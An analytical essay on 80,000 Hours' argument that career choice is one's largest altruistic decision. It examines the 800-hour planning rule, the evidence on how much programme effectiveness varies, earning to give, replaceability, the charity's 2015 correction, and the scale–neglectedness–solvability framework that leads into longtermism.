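# "80,000 hours in a career": career choice as one's largest altruistic decision

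## The argument that a career is one's largest chance to do good

80,000 Hours is a charity that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do good. Its name refers to the number of hours in a working life, roughly. It began from the idea, called the career argument here, that choosing a career is most people's largest altruistic decision, because a career takes so much time and careers differ so much in the good they do. Benjamin Todd, a student of physics and philosophy at Oxford, and William MacAskill, a doctoral student in philosophy there, founded the charity in 2011.

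In 80,000 Hours' *Introduction* to its current career guide, Todd begins his account of the founding with a lunchtime seminar. The Oxford ethicist Toby Ord went through hundreds of studies of what it costs to save a life in different countries, and the gaps were far wider than Todd had supposed. Todd and MacAskill began to ask what such gaps meant for their own choice of work. In February 2011 they gave a lecture on their first answers, and five of the roughly thirty people who attended decided to change their plans completely. Several asked for an organisation. The organisation was called High Impact Careers for about a year, according to the EA Forum's entry *80,000 Hours*. 80,000 Hours traces its later name to MacAskill's 2013 paper *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, which opens by remarking that a choice of career typically determines how one spends over 80,000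 hours.

80,000 Hours belongs to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to help others most, and acts on the findings. Three terms recur throughout the charity's publications. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. Career capital means the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that let a person do more good later. Personal fit is how well a person is likely to do in a job compared with others who might do it.

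### The arithmetic and the 800-hour rule

Working forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for forty years comes to 80,000 hours. The guide equates this with roughly a third of an adult's waking life. That is right for the forty working years, which contain about 234,000 waking hours at sixteen a day, but over an adulthood of sixty years the share is less than a quarter. The 80,000 figure is about right for a full-time career, though part-time work, long breaks or early retirement all reduce it.

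80,000 Hours uses the total number of hours in a career to work out how long a person should be willing to spend planning one. If planning could make the whole career 1% more useful, it would be worth spending up to 800 hours on it, or twenty weeks of full-time work. The charity's *This is your most important decision*, an article from a series it stopped updating in 2023, includes the same rule and a more extreme comparison. Someone who would spend six minutes discussing where to go for a two-hour dinner is spending 5% of the dinner's length on the choice, and 5% of a career is 4,000 hours.

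The 800 hours are a break-even point. If an average working hour does one unit of good, the whole career does 80,000 units, and a 1% improvement adds 800. Deliberating for 800 hours uses up the same amount, so a person who took that long would gain nothing on balance, while one who found the same improvement in 40 hours would be 760 units ahead.

This depends on two assumptions. The first is that deliberation causes the improvement. A person who would have taken the better job anyway gains nothing by deliberating, and if deliberation has only a one-in-four chance of leading to the better job, the ceiling falls to 200 hours. The second is that an hour spent deliberating would otherwise have done no more good than an average working hour. For a student with a free summer, it would probably have done less, but for a surgeon or an official in the middle of useful work, it might have done much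 more.

Nobody can measure a 1% difference in the good that two careers do, so the rule matters only if the available careers differ by much more than that.

### How far careers differ

For a career to be one's largest chance to do good, careers must differ greatly in the good they do, people must be able to foresee the difference when they choose, and the choice must be hard to undo. The length of a career is not enough on its own, since people spend more hours asleep than at work and no one regards sleep as an altruistic decision. If all jobs did equal good, the choice of job would not change how much good a person did in 80,000 hours.

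The best evidence for large differences in effectiveness comes from health programmes. MacAskill cites the Disease Control Priorities Project's finding that the best health programmes in the developing world produce 60 times as much benefit as the median programme for the same resources. The project's second edition (DCP2) compared about a hundred interventions by how many years of healthy life each saved per dollar. Ord's 2013 analysis of these data persuaded many early effective altruists that the choice among good causes mattered as much as the decision to help at all.

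A decade later, 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness* (2023) checked whether the pattern held elsewhere. It collected every comparable dataset its author could find and measured the most cost-effective 2.5% of programmes against the rest.

| Programmes compared | Best 2.5% as a multiple of the median | Best 2.5% as a multiple of the mean |
|---|---|---|
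| Health, developing countries (DCP2) | 52 | 11 |
| Public health, UK | 120 | 15 |
| Social policy, US (beneficial programmes only) | 68 | 16 |
| Education, low- and middle-income countries | 220 | 20 |
| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | 18 | 8 |
| Education, UK | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The pattern is fairly consistent. 80,000 Hours reports that members of the public guess the best charities to be about 50% better than average at saving lives, while experts in global health think they are about 100 times as good as average. The British education figures are the exception in the table, with much the smallest spread. They rest mostly on meta-analyses, which pool many studies and so contain less random error than single estimates. The spread may also be smaller because the UK programmes are fewer and more alike, but some of the spread in the other rows is surely noise.

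80,000 Hours makes this criticism of its own evidence at length. If a thousand people buy lottery tickets and one wins, the payoffs differ enormously even though every ticket was worth the same before the draw. Differences between programmes may partly reflect the same kind of luck, with a few succeeding among many that looked equally promising. Measurement error has a similar effect, because the programme at the top of a list is likely to be one whose impact was overestimated. Later estimates of that programme will tend to be lower, which statisticians call regression to the mean, and the drop can be severe. One method of correction implies that the best programmes are about half as good as they look if the estimates correlate with the truth at 0.9, and one-fiftieth as good if the correlation is 0.5.

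DCP2 estimated that insecticide-treated bednets saved 90 years of healthy life per $1,000. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has since studied nets closely, and its 2022 estimates imply about 6 years. Other donors had already used up some opportunities, which explains part of the fall, but 80,000 Hours attributes most of it to error in the original figure. Nets were still among the best buys GiveWell could find.

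The comparison with the median also overstates the benefit of choosing well. Someone who picks a programme at random may hit a good one by luck, so their expected impact is the mean, which in DCP2 is about four times the median. Taking all this into account, the article estimates that the best measurable programmes in a field do perhaps 3 to 10 times as much good as the mean, with the lower end more likely. Including programmes that are hard to measure, such as research and lobbying, might widen the gap by another factor of 2 to 10, though the article acknowledges that this is a guess.

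### From programmes to a person's choice

Even if the best programmes do five times as much good per dollar as the average, a graduate who joins one will not necessarily do five times as much good, because the figure measures what money buys. A recruit's contribution depends on whether the programme is short of people or funds, how well the recruit does the job, and who would otherwise have done it (the problem of replaceability). Graduates must also choose among the jobs they are offered, and the best programme may have no vacancy. MacAskill in effect concedes this in the paper by using the 60-fold figure as a reason to donate, since a donor can pick the best programme but a job-seeker probably cannot get work at the very best cause.

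80,000 Hours therefore bases its largest claims about careers on an argument rather than on these datasets. *Why some of your career options probably have 100x the impact* multiplies three factors: how pressing the problem is, how large a contribution the path allows, and personal fit. An option ten times better on each would be a thousand times better overall. The article settles on a lower estimate, of a path that is often 10 times and sometimes over 100 times better than the reader's present plan. Even this estimate needs care, because multiplication compounds errors as well as advantages. A person who overrates an option twofold on each factor overrates it eightfold overall, and the option with the highest estimated product is the most likely to have been overrated. A gain on one factor can also bring a loss on another, as when someone moves to a more pressing problem for which they have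 less talent.

People choosing a career at twenty-two may not be able to foresee much of the difference it will make. 80,000 Hours' *Starter guide* (2022) warns that people find it hard to predict where they will fit best, that the charity is rarely more than about 70% confident in its answers, and that its positions often change every couple of years. MacAskill expects that the cause that looks best now will not look best in thirty years.

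These doubts count against the idea of picking the best career, but the career argument requires only that thinking improves the choice on average. If careful choosers ended up doing 20% more good than they would have done otherwise, each would have gained the equivalent of 16,000 working hours, far more than the 800 hours spent thinking. A gain of that size is plausible, given how widely programmes seem to differ even after correction, but no one has shown it. The datasets compare programmes with each other, and none follows people who deliberated and people who did not. 80,000 Hours says that more than 3,000 readers changed their plans because of its advice, but these readers are reporting that they expect to do more good, not that they have done it.

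The claim that the choice is hard to undo is the weakest of the four. People change jobs, and few decisions commit all 80,000 hours. The *Starter guide* advises readers to revise their best guess every one to three years, explore until about 24, build career capital until about 35, and then concentrate on using it. A job held for four years takes 8,000 hours, so a 1% improvement in that job justifies 80 hours of thought, a tenth of the 800 hours justified by the same improvement over a whole career. Early choices do limit later ones, because not all skills and contacts transfer; MacAskill thinks it would be difficult to move from poverty relief into green technology. But the readers who changed direction are evidence that many careers can be redirected. The argument applies better to a series of decisions, each with less at stake than the whole career, and trying a job for a year can then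 be worth more than another few hundred hours of reflection.

Not everyone has such decisions to make. MacAskill holds that almost everyone in a rich country can choose how to earn a living. A reader commenting on Lange's *Should You Switch to an Altruistic Career*, a prize essay on an Oxford ethics blog, objected that most of the world's workers take whatever work they can find, and that even in developed countries many people can hope at most for a similar job with slightly better pay. 80,000 Hours directs its advice at people who have options and the security to make helping others a main goal, so "most people" in the career argument has to mean most people in that group.

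### A career against a donation

Donating money is the obvious alternative to career choice as one's largest chance to do good. 80,000 Hours ranks the choice of career first, then where to donate and which ideas to spread, with volunteering and everyday consumption last. It uses carbon emissions to compare donating with changing one's consumption. A typical Briton emits five tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and a typical American fifteen, so that is the most either could save by cutting their own emissions to zero. 80,000 Hours expects well-chosen climate charities to prevent a tonne of emissions for under $10, so giving $1,000 a year would do around ten times as much.

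This shows that donations do more good than lifestyle changes, but it is weaker evidence that career choice does more good than donations. A graduate who earns $50,000 a year and donates a tenth of it for forty years gives $200,000. At about $5,000 per life, close to GiveWell's 2022 estimate for malaria nets in some countries, that would save about forty people without the graduate changing jobs.

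Whether direct work (doing good through the job itself) would achieve more than donating a tenth of one's salary depends on where the work is. If we assume, crudely, that an employee's labour is worth its salary to the employer, then giving a tenth of that salary to a programme 3 to 10 times better than the average does between 0.3 and 1 times as much good as working full-time at an average programme. The same gift does only a tenth as much good as a full-time job at one of the best programmes. Career choice therefore matters more than donating for people who can get work somewhere unusually effective, but for others the two are closer than the slogan suggests. Donating also has practical advantages, since donors can change the recipient in minutes and evaluators publish advice on where to give.

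Some versions of the argument avoid comparing careers with donations by how they define a career. EA Funds' *80,000 Hours*, a page for prospective donors to the charity, counts the donations that a career makes possible as part of the career. By that definition, a career is nearly always the larger chance to do good, except for heirs to large estates, because most people's money comes from their work. Where to send the money is still a separate decision, and it may do more good for the effort it takes.

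### Whether anyone must choose an altruistic career

Before 2011 the few philosophers who wrote about careers mostly asked whether a person may choose a career that is not altruistic. MacAskill lists Norman Care's article "Career Choice" (1984) among the arguments that one may not. Unger (1996) gave the harshest version of this argument in *Living High and Letting Die*. A professor of corporate law could leave a fulfilling post, earn far more at a top firm, give most of the income to save distant children and still be modestly well off. Unger concluded that for many such professors staying put is seriously wrong, that much the same holds for many economists and natural scientists, and that young philosophers should look for better-paid fields. Unger estimated that $200 would save a child, about a twenty-fifth of GiveWell's later figure for nets. The same donation would now save fewer lives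 than Unger supposed, though not so few that the argument fails.

Sarah Buss argued in 2006 that none of the usual defences of pursuing one's own less helpful projects succeeds. Lange replies that a career one has already built has a value to its owner beyond its usefulness, as a pen does after fifteen years in the same pocket, and that this can justify keeping the career or changing it only slowly. This reply offers less to a student who has yet to start a career, because it assumes a project already under way.

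In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, Cholbi (2020) argues against the "maximalist view" that people must choose the work that does the most good overall. Cholbi's answer, which also applies to the student, relies on a distinction between a career, the sort of work a person does, and a job, the particular post.

Cholbi compares choosing a career to choosing whom to marry. Suppose Stella adores Truman and proposes to him. Her family and their friends all hope he will accept, but he does not care for her enough, and marrying her would be devastating for him. Even though more people would be happy if he accepted, he has no duty to, because marriage is an identity-based choice, one in which a person settles who they are and who they will become. Cholbi views careers the same way, quoting Care's idea that one may be, "in important part, one's career". If morality does not require people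 to marry for the general good, it should not require them to choose a career for that reason either, so long as the career is not wrong in itself, as an assassin's is.

The moral standard for choosing a job is stricter, but it does not require doing the most good possible. Gina, a biochemist, has two offers. A university wants her to do immunology research, which she would enjoy and which may one day yield treatments for unpleasant but not deadly diseases. A company wants her to lobby for the approval of a drug that could prolong the lives of hundreds of premature babies a year. On the maximalist view, she must take the company's offer. Cholbi objects that this demand would never end, since once the drug was approved another would come along and she would have to lobby for that one too. Several of her classmates could also do the lobbying, so it is unclear why Gina must.

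According to Cholbi, Gina owes a fair share, which is the part of the collective task of improving the world that would fall to her if everyone did their part. People owe more if they have prospered under just arrangements or have more jobs to choose from. A person's share does not grow when others shirk theirs, and those who cannot find a suitable job can meet their share through volunteering or gifts. Cholbi thinks the university job meets Gina's share.

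The marriage analogy is persuasive against Unger but imperfect. Most jobs, unlike marriages, exist because somebody else needs the work done, so it is less odd to ask how much good a job does. Cholbi also allows that fair shares may not be precisely measurable, and without some measure it is difficult to say whether Gina has done hers or merely taken the job she preferred. And a child may still go without help even when everyone who might have helped has already done a fair share.

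None of this need undermine the career argument, provided that it keeps to MacAskill's question. He asks what one has "most altruistic reason to do", meaning what to do in so far as one wants to be altruistic. He says at the outset that he is not asking what a person is obliged to do, or even what a person has most reason to do all things considered. Cholbi, who thinks it would be admirable of Gina to take the lobbying job, can accept a ranking of careers on those terms and deny only that anyone must take the top-ranked one. But an argument about altruistic reasons alone cannot establish the current guide's unqualified claim that choosing a career is the most important decision its readers will ever make. It can show Gina which job would help more people, but she would still have to weigh that against the laboratory.

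## 2011 to 2015: earning to give and the argument from replaceability

MacAskill introduced 80,000 Hours to the public in November 2011 with a defence of banking. In a blog post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, *Banking as an ethical career* (2011), he estimated that a banker could earn well over £6 million, and that half of this would pay for several charity workers. The charity first called the idea professional philanthropy and later earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. More than 40 people had joined by November 2011, and MacAskill expected each of them to save over 10,000 lives. Six months later, in a debate in the Oxford Left Review's *Issue 7* (2012), Todd and a fellow member, Sebastian Farquhar, estimated that a moderately successful donor would save just over 2,000.

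### Sophie's two job offers

Guides to ethical careers usually recommended charity work because it makes a difference. In his 2013 paper, MacAskill argued that people who want to make a difference should usually do something other than charity work. His example is Sophie, a graduate with two offers. She can work as a charity doctor in the developing world for an average of $50,000 a year, or she can take a job that pays an average of $150,000, give away two-thirds and live on the same $50,000.

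MacAskill gives four arguments for the second offer. The first is the difference in pay, since Sophie's $100,000 would cover the wages of someone to do the charity job in her place and of another worker. The second is that money is fungible, so she can send it to the best programme she knows of. The third is that she can redirect it if the evidence about causes changes. The fourth is replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the same good, or harm, in the job. Charity posts attract many applicants, and if Sophie would save ten lives a week and the runner-up nine, she adds only one by taking the post. Someone else would also fill the lucrative job if she turned it down, but that person would probably give little away, so nearly all the good her donations do depends on her.

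On MacAskill's conservative guess, a typical graduate could fund two charity workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and half the good she would have done there would have happened anyway. Her giving would therefore do 40 times as much good as her working for the charity (2 × 10 ÷ 0.5). From this he draws his Weak Claim, that giving from a well-paid and morally innocuous career is typically ethically preferable to working for a charity. His examples of people in innocuous careers include engineers, pharmacists, pilots and actuaries.

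The result is very sensitive to what one assumes about the charity job. The figures below, apart from MacAskill's own, are only an illustration.

| Assumptions about Sophie's charity job | Good done by giving, as a multiple of direct work |
|---|---|
| MacAskill's: an average charity, half her work counterfactual | 40 |
| An average charity, 80% of her work counterfactual | 25 |
| The best charity, 80% of her work counterfactual | 2.5 |

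Most of the 40 comes from the assumption that Sophie can donate to the best charity but cannot work there. Without it, the calculation depends on whether the charity could use donations to hire someone about as good as she is. MacAskill assumes it could, for $50,000 each. But a charity that has money and cannot find good people may value a good hire at far more than her salary. If 80% of Sophie's work there would not have been done without her, she does more good by joining such a charity once it values her work at over $125,000 a year, or 2.5 times her pay.

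MacAskill discounts Sophie's own work because others would have done some of it, but he counts in full the work of the two people she pays, even though they might otherwise have been useful at another charity. If half of their work would also have happened without her money, the 40 in his calculation becomes 20.

MacAskill considers the practical objections that a person in a lucrative job may burn out, fail to advance, or adopt the values of richer colleagues and stop giving. He suggests joining a community of donors, publicly announcing one's intentions, or even signing a binding deed. He also thinks a graduate could try the career for a year or two to find out how serious the risks are. A graduate can accept a good deal of risk if the true multiple is 40, but if it is 2.5, a 50% chance of stopping donations early would remove much of the advantage.

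### Careers that do harm

The paper's Strong Claim is that giving from a better-paid but morally controversial career is often preferable to giving from a worse-paid innocuous one. MacAskill calls a career morally controversial if there is typically a strong reason against it that does not depend on the overall consequences, such as a rule against harming people. His examples are petrochemicals, parts of the arms industry and speculation on wheat.

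A doctor may not kill one patient to give five others her organs. MacAskill argues that a philanthropist who profits from harmful work is doing something different if someone else would otherwise have taken the job and done at least as much harm. If Sophie becomes a petrochemical engineer in place of someone who would have caused at least as much carbon dioxide to be emitted, nobody is worse off for her choice, and the people who receive her donations are better off. MacAskill likens her to Jim, a character in an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim can save nineteen people by killing one who would otherwise have died with them. Williams himself thought that Jim should probably do it.

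A wheat trader cannot say that her taking the job leaves nobody worse off, because she will make different trades from her replacement and so harm different people. Here MacAskill appeals to the doctrine of double effect, which permits a harm that is an unintended side effect of pursuing a much greater good. If the trader does less damage than her replacement would have, she is like someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If she does more, she is like a pilot who bombs a munitions factory knowing that some civilians will die, and the benefit must be much larger than the harm. His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, kept them deliberately inefficient, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

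Schindler's example helps a trader's case less than it seems to. He reduced the harm by doing his job badly, and a trader who did that would lose the bonus she meant to give away. MacAskill also says both that controversial jobs pay more because fewer people want them and that plenty of people are waiting to fill them. These claims are in tension, because if reluctance to do the work pushes up the pay, then one more willing applicant is of some use to the employer.

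The first reader to comment on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's 2011 post asked to join 80,000 Hours as a hit man. He said he would earn ten times as much as a banker, someone else would do the killing if he declined, and he would fund only the best causes. MacAskill replied that a hit man, unlike a banker, harms people as a means of making money. In the paper he puts hit men, drug dealers and concentration camp guards in a separate class of reprehensible careers, which he does not defend.

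*If you want to do the most good, maybe you shouldn’t work…*, a 2015 post about Wall Street jobs on the same Oxford Uehiro Centre blog, objects that the replaceability argument contains no such limit. Its example is Pablo Escobar, who built schools and health centres. A drug dealer can always say that someone worse would take over. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested in a comment that reprehensible careers involve acts wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of rights. The blogger replied with the case of ten hit men who each give the same victim a dose of poison too small to kill alone. But all ten intend the death, so their acts are still wrong under the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine gives a weaker basis for condemning a trader who foresees, but does not intend, that her trades will contribute to hunger.

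The post's other objection is that the harm done in finance may outweigh the good done by the donations. A donor can easily count the lives her gifts save, but the lives her work damages are very hard to count, and the damage troubles her less because she shares responsibility for it. The post quotes Brooke Allen, who had spent three decades on Wall Street, as saying that to undo the harm they had caused, everyone in mortgage securitisation would have to give "more than they have ever made." The post does not estimate the harm itself, and one commenter, citing Adam Smith, disputed that speculation in food causes hunger. Even if Allen is right about the industry, a recruit is responsible only for the difference she makes, which depends on how far she merely takes someone else's place.

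### Integrity

In another of Williams's examples, a chemical weapons factory offers George a job. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the work with far more zeal. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse. Under a morality concerned only with results, a person's deepest commitments count no more than anyone else's, and Williams believed that living by it would alienate people from whatever gives their lives meaning.

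MacAskill accepts the point about George but thinks that most graduates are in a different position. Many have no deep commitment against finance or oil, and some are too young to have formed deep commitments. Others have a commitment that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may loathe oil companies for harming the climate, but if she could protect it better by working for one and donating her pay, MacAskill thinks integrity requires her to revise her aversion. He cites Friedrich Engels, who hated working at a capitalist firm but did so to fund Karl Marx's research.

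The argument from mistaken commitments works only if the campaigner's commitment is to the state of the climate. If she is instead committed to taking no part in damaging it, she has made no mistake, and this sort of commitment gives George his reason. Engels is also a complicated example. Pete Mills, who argued against Todd and Farquhar in the Oxford Left Review, pointed out that the double life drove Engels to illness, depression and breakdown, and doubted that a successful banker today could publicly attack an employer and keep the job.

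In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her 2015 review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* for the London Review of Books, Srinivasan applies the same thought to careers. She argues that one should not deal in subprime mortgages even if the good effects would outweigh the bad, because "it's your life, and it matters, morally speaking, what you do with it". In *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, the Oxford philosopher Jeff McMahan replies to her and to other critics who draw on Williams. He argues that if having a life of one's own can excuse a person from saving a stranger, it should also excuse killing a stranger when that matters as much to one's projects. This is a good reply to people who use Williams to limit how much they must give, but it does not answer Srinivasan's remark about mortgages, since someone who refuses to sell them is not asking to be excused from anything.

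### Institutions

Mills's main objection in the Oxford Left Review was political. A philanthropic banker's donations depend on her company's profits, so a tax on the wealthy or a strike abroad threatens them, and she acquires an interest in the system that keeps the people she helps poor. Todd and Farquhar replied that earning to give can also fund political work. Someone who could fund several campaigners would do more good that way than by campaigning herself, unless equally skilled campaigners were scarce. Mills answered that no such calculation could have recommended the civil rights movement, because nobody could have worked out its expected value beforehand.

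Srinivasan makes a similar point using one of MacAskill's estimates. MacAskill had valued an Oxford student's running for Parliament at £8 million, based partly on the historical odds, about one in thirty, that such a student becomes an MP. Srinivasan observes that to do the same for an anti-capitalist revolutionary, he would have to put a probability and a value on an unrecognisably different world. She concludes that effective altruists take the world as given, assume that everyone else will carry on as usual, and leave institutions as they are.

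McMahan thinks they are right to make that assumption. "I am neither a community nor a state," he writes, and a person can only decide what to do given what others will do. He thinks some people should work for institutional reform and others should relieve poverty directly, just as a doctor who treats the victims of a war is not at fault for failing to end it. This answers the complaint about individualism, but the complaint about measurement remains, because a careers adviser who can estimate the value of malaria nets but not of political movements will tend to recommend the nets, regardless of which does more good.

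McMahan was more impressed by development economists, who argue that foreign charities can undermine better work by governments and help dictators stay in power by keeping discontent manageable. If they are right, Sophie's donations are worth less than the cost-effectiveness figures imply, wherever she earns the money. Philosophers still disagree about what the institutional objection is. Alexander Dietz interpreted it as the claim that effective altruists neglect collective obligations, but Berkey (2019), in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, denies that the critics meant this.

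### The candidate who does not get the job

The simple version of replaceability compares Sophie only with the runner-up. In his Oxford thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) called this the Simple Analysis and objected that the runner-up takes another job and displaces someone there, who displaces someone else in turn. The full effect of Sophie's choice is the sum of the effects at every step.

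Suppose the runner-up, who would have saved nine lives a week in Sophie's post, goes to a second charity and saves nine there. He displaces someone who would have saved eight and who now leaves for work that saves nobody. The two charities save seventeen lives a week without Sophie and nineteen with her. She therefore contributes two lives a week, not the one that the Simple Analysis gives, and a longer chain of displacements could make her contribution larger. The same reasoning weakens the defence of harmful jobs, since the engineer whom Sophie displaces may go to another oil company.

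80,000 Hours' early article *The replaceability effect* mentions the chain but calls its effects small because banking is so competitive. Competition may mean that the runner-up is nearly as good at banking, but we can't infer from it where he goes next. In 2013 the researcher Paul Christiano argued that nobody could trace all the steps and that it made more sense to ask how one additional worker affects the labour market as a whole. In his view, people who choose jobs for altruistic reasons slightly change what the workforce is willing to do, and so which jobs exist.

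MacAskill and Todd then asked for an economic answer to the narrower question of how many jobs of a given type are added when one more person enters the field. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) answers with the textbook model of supply and demand. An extra applicant lowers the wage very slightly, which leads some employers to hire more and some workers to leave. If *d* is the elasticity of demand (how strongly employers respond to the wage) and *s* is the elasticity of supply (how strongly workers do), the number of added jobs is *d*/(*s* + *d*). This is half a job if employers and workers respond equally strongly, and a quarter if workers respond three times as strongly as employers.

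The article puts the number near zero where licences or training places are fixed, as at medical school, and below 0.5 in banking and consultancy, where people can easily find other work. For charities it suggests between 0.5 and 1, because people who badly want to work for a charity do not leave when pay falls slightly. These are informed guesses, as economists have few estimates for single industries. On these figures, MacAskill's assumption that half of Sophie's charity work would have happened anyway seems to be at the pessimistic end of the range. If a new banker adds 0.4 of a banking job, she also adds about 0.4 of the harm that goes with it.

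Some employers do not fit the model. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm popular with people earning to give, which hired every qualified applicant it could find, so someone who joined would displace nobody. Christiano commented that the firm would probably raise its standards as the field filled up, which would bring the effect closer to what supply and demand predict. In another comment, Todd put the usual figure at 0.2 to 0.8 jobs and denied that 80,000 Hours had ever told people their direct impact in a harmful career was zero.

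### The correction of July 2015

In July 2015 Todd published a correction, *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. He acknowledged that 80,000 Hours had at times suggested that a person's direct impact was typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. He now rejected, in most circumstances, the arguments that harm does not matter because someone else would do it, and that a job at a good charity achieves little because someone else would take it. He argued that a very harmful job still does a lot of harm even if only half of its effect is counterfactual. Employers often told 80,000 Hours that they found it very hard to hire, so the next candidate might be much worse or might not exist. Todd apologised, and worried that the replaceability argument had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including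 80,000 Hours.

He added that shooting someone is wrong even if a hit man is about to do so. The example rules out replaceability as a complete excuse but does not refute the Strong Claim, because in MacAskill's cases the harm comes with a much larger benefit to others.

Todd kept the distinction between direct and counterfactual impact, and still thought that replaceability favoured earning to give, because so few people donate 30% or more of their income that such gifts would almost certainly not be made otherwise. But he now called this a relatively weak argument. He gave more weight to the flexibility of money, the good research on how to spend it, the career capital that high-earning jobs often provide, and the fact that some people are unusually good at making money.

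The correction did little to weaken the 40-fold estimate. Even if all of Sophie's charity work were counterfactual, the multiple would fall only to 20. MacAskill made a different case for direct work in another post that month. 80,000 Hours (2015) polled four of its staff on what share of altruistic graduates, if open to any path, should earn to give in the long term, and their answers ranged from 10% to 20%. MacAskill's main reason was that effective altruist organisations generally reported a greater shortage of talent than of money. Good Ventures, a foundation with billions of dollars, planned to spend most of its funds within 30 to 40 years, and a few successful donors could each already pay several salaries. He also regretted having led with earning to give as a marketing strategy, because people remembered the idea and thought it was all the charity advised.

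The Oxford Uehiro Centre's blogger noticed that harm was not among these reasons. But according to Srinivasan, MacAskill had also changed his mind about harm, and no longer recommended the parts of banking that he thought did direct harm, such as creating risks that taxpayers would unknowingly bear.

Not everyone in the movement agreed with the new advice. *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give long term* suggested a share closer to 50%, and possibly as high as 80%. MacAskill himself soon qualified the advice in *Should you switch away from earning to give*. Only 10% of those at the movement's main conference planned to earn to give in the long term, fewer than the 15% he had proposed, and organisations surveyed there said they were only slightly shorter of people than of funds. He suggested that people ask a prospective employer how large a donation it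 would accept in place of hiring them. If Sophie's charity compared her with its next-best applicant and named a figure above $100,000 a year, she would do more good by taking the job.

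## 2016 to 2024: from donations to work on AI risk

After 2015, 80,000 Hours recommended direct work to most of its readers, who then had to decide which problem to work on. Its article *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* argues that this may be the decision that most affects how much good a career does.

### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

The problem framework ranks world problems by three factors. Scale is how much better the world would be without the problem. Solvability is the share of the problem that doubling the resources devoted to it would solve. A problem is more neglected the fewer resources it already receives. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving devised the framework, and 80,000 Hours (2017) replaced a looser qualitative score for solvability with this numerical definition. With this definition, multiplying the three factors gives the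 good that one more worker would do.

*V* is the good done by solving the whole problem, *s* is the share of it that doubling the workforce would solve, and *R* is the current number of workers. One more worker enlarges the workforce by 1/*R*, which should solve about *s*/*R* of the problem and so do about *V* × *s*/*R* of good. 80,000 Hours thinks returns probably diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling solves the same amount. The exact figure is then 1.44 times as large for every problem, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

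All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Large, crowded problem | Smaller, neglected problem |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving it (*V*) | 100 million units | 10 million units |
| Share solved by doubling the workforce for a year (*s*) | 10% | 5% |
| Present workers (*R*) | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Good done by one extra worker in a year | 100 units | 500 units |

Solving the larger problem would do ten times as much good, and it is twice as solvable. But an extra worker does five times as much good on the smaller problem, because only a hundredth as many people work on it.

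The result depends heavily on the 5% figure. If doubling the workforce would solve only 0.5% of the smaller problem, an extra worker there does 50 units of good, half as much as on the large one. At 1%, an extra worker does equal good on either problem. For a disease like malaria, past programmes give some idea of this share. Where a solution needs techniques not yet invented, 80,000 Hours relies on judgement calls, ideally informed by a survey of experts. Even experts probably could not tell 5% from 0.5%.

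The ranking also depends on how each problem is defined. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an unusually promising part of it, and 80,000 Hours admits that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it.

*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the EA Forum, objects that effective altruists prize neglectedness with very little justification. The objection seems right about people who treat neglectedness alone as a sign that a problem deserves more work, because a problem may be neglected because it is hard. Few researchers try to prevent ageing, for example, partly because many scientists think it is very hard. Within the formula, dividing by *R* is only arithmetic, but it magnifies errors about solvability more when *R* is small. In the example, an error of one percentage point in *s* changes the answer by 10 units for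 the crowded problem and by 100 for the neglected one.

### From a problem to a job

The formula describes a typical extra worker, so readers have to adjust it for personal fit. 80,000 Hours says the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. Someone a tenth as productive as a typical worker on the smaller problem would do 50 units of good a year there, and would do more good on the large problem if they could be average at it.

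Career capital can reverse this. Suppose two years of study would make the same person average at the smaller problem. Over ten years they would do 4,000 units of good (eight years at 500), compared with 1,000 if they had started on the large problem at once. If they couldn't find a job in the new field, they would spend those eight years on the large problem instead. Study would still be worthwhile if their chance of finding a job were more than one in sixteen. On these numbers, advice to retrain could be right on average even if most people who took it never got the job.

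The choice of problem also affects which career capital is worth having. The charity's guide had encouraged readers to build it early, and many took this to mean working in consulting or technology start-ups. *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours' public list of its errors, says that by the end of 2017 the charity thought these jobs were rarely the best start for people focused on its top problems, and that most of these people should enter a recommended path directly or perhaps go to graduate school. The charity took another year to add a note to the old article.

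### Longtermism and the ranking of AI

The charity began with global health because money and work go much further in poor countries, as Todd explains in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*. It then looked for even larger or more neglected problems, and considered factory farming before turning to future generations. Longtermism is the view that helping future generations should be a key moral priority. Todd's simplified calculation is that if the Earth stays habitable for 100 million years, with one generation a century, a million generations are still to come.

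He illustrates the difference this makes with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. For someone who cares only about people alive today, the second is about 1% worse. For a longtermist it is far worse, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild.

Longtermism therefore greatly increases the estimated scale of any problem that could end civilisation or leave it permanently worse off. It also suggests why such problems are neglected, since future people cannot vote or buy anything, but it does not make them more solvable. With a million generations at stake, even a tiny reduction in risk that nobody could verify may seem to outweigh every other good a person could do.

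The charity's own scoring table is less extreme than this. 80,000 Hours gives a 0.1% reduction in the risk of extinction the same score as a health programme that saves 100 million years of healthy life every year. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, with an assumed average of forty years left, the reduction saves 320 million years in expectation. The health programme would save as many in a little over three years. A person can therefore accept the table's scoring without valuing future generations, though they would still need to believe that the risk is substantial and that one more worker could reduce it.

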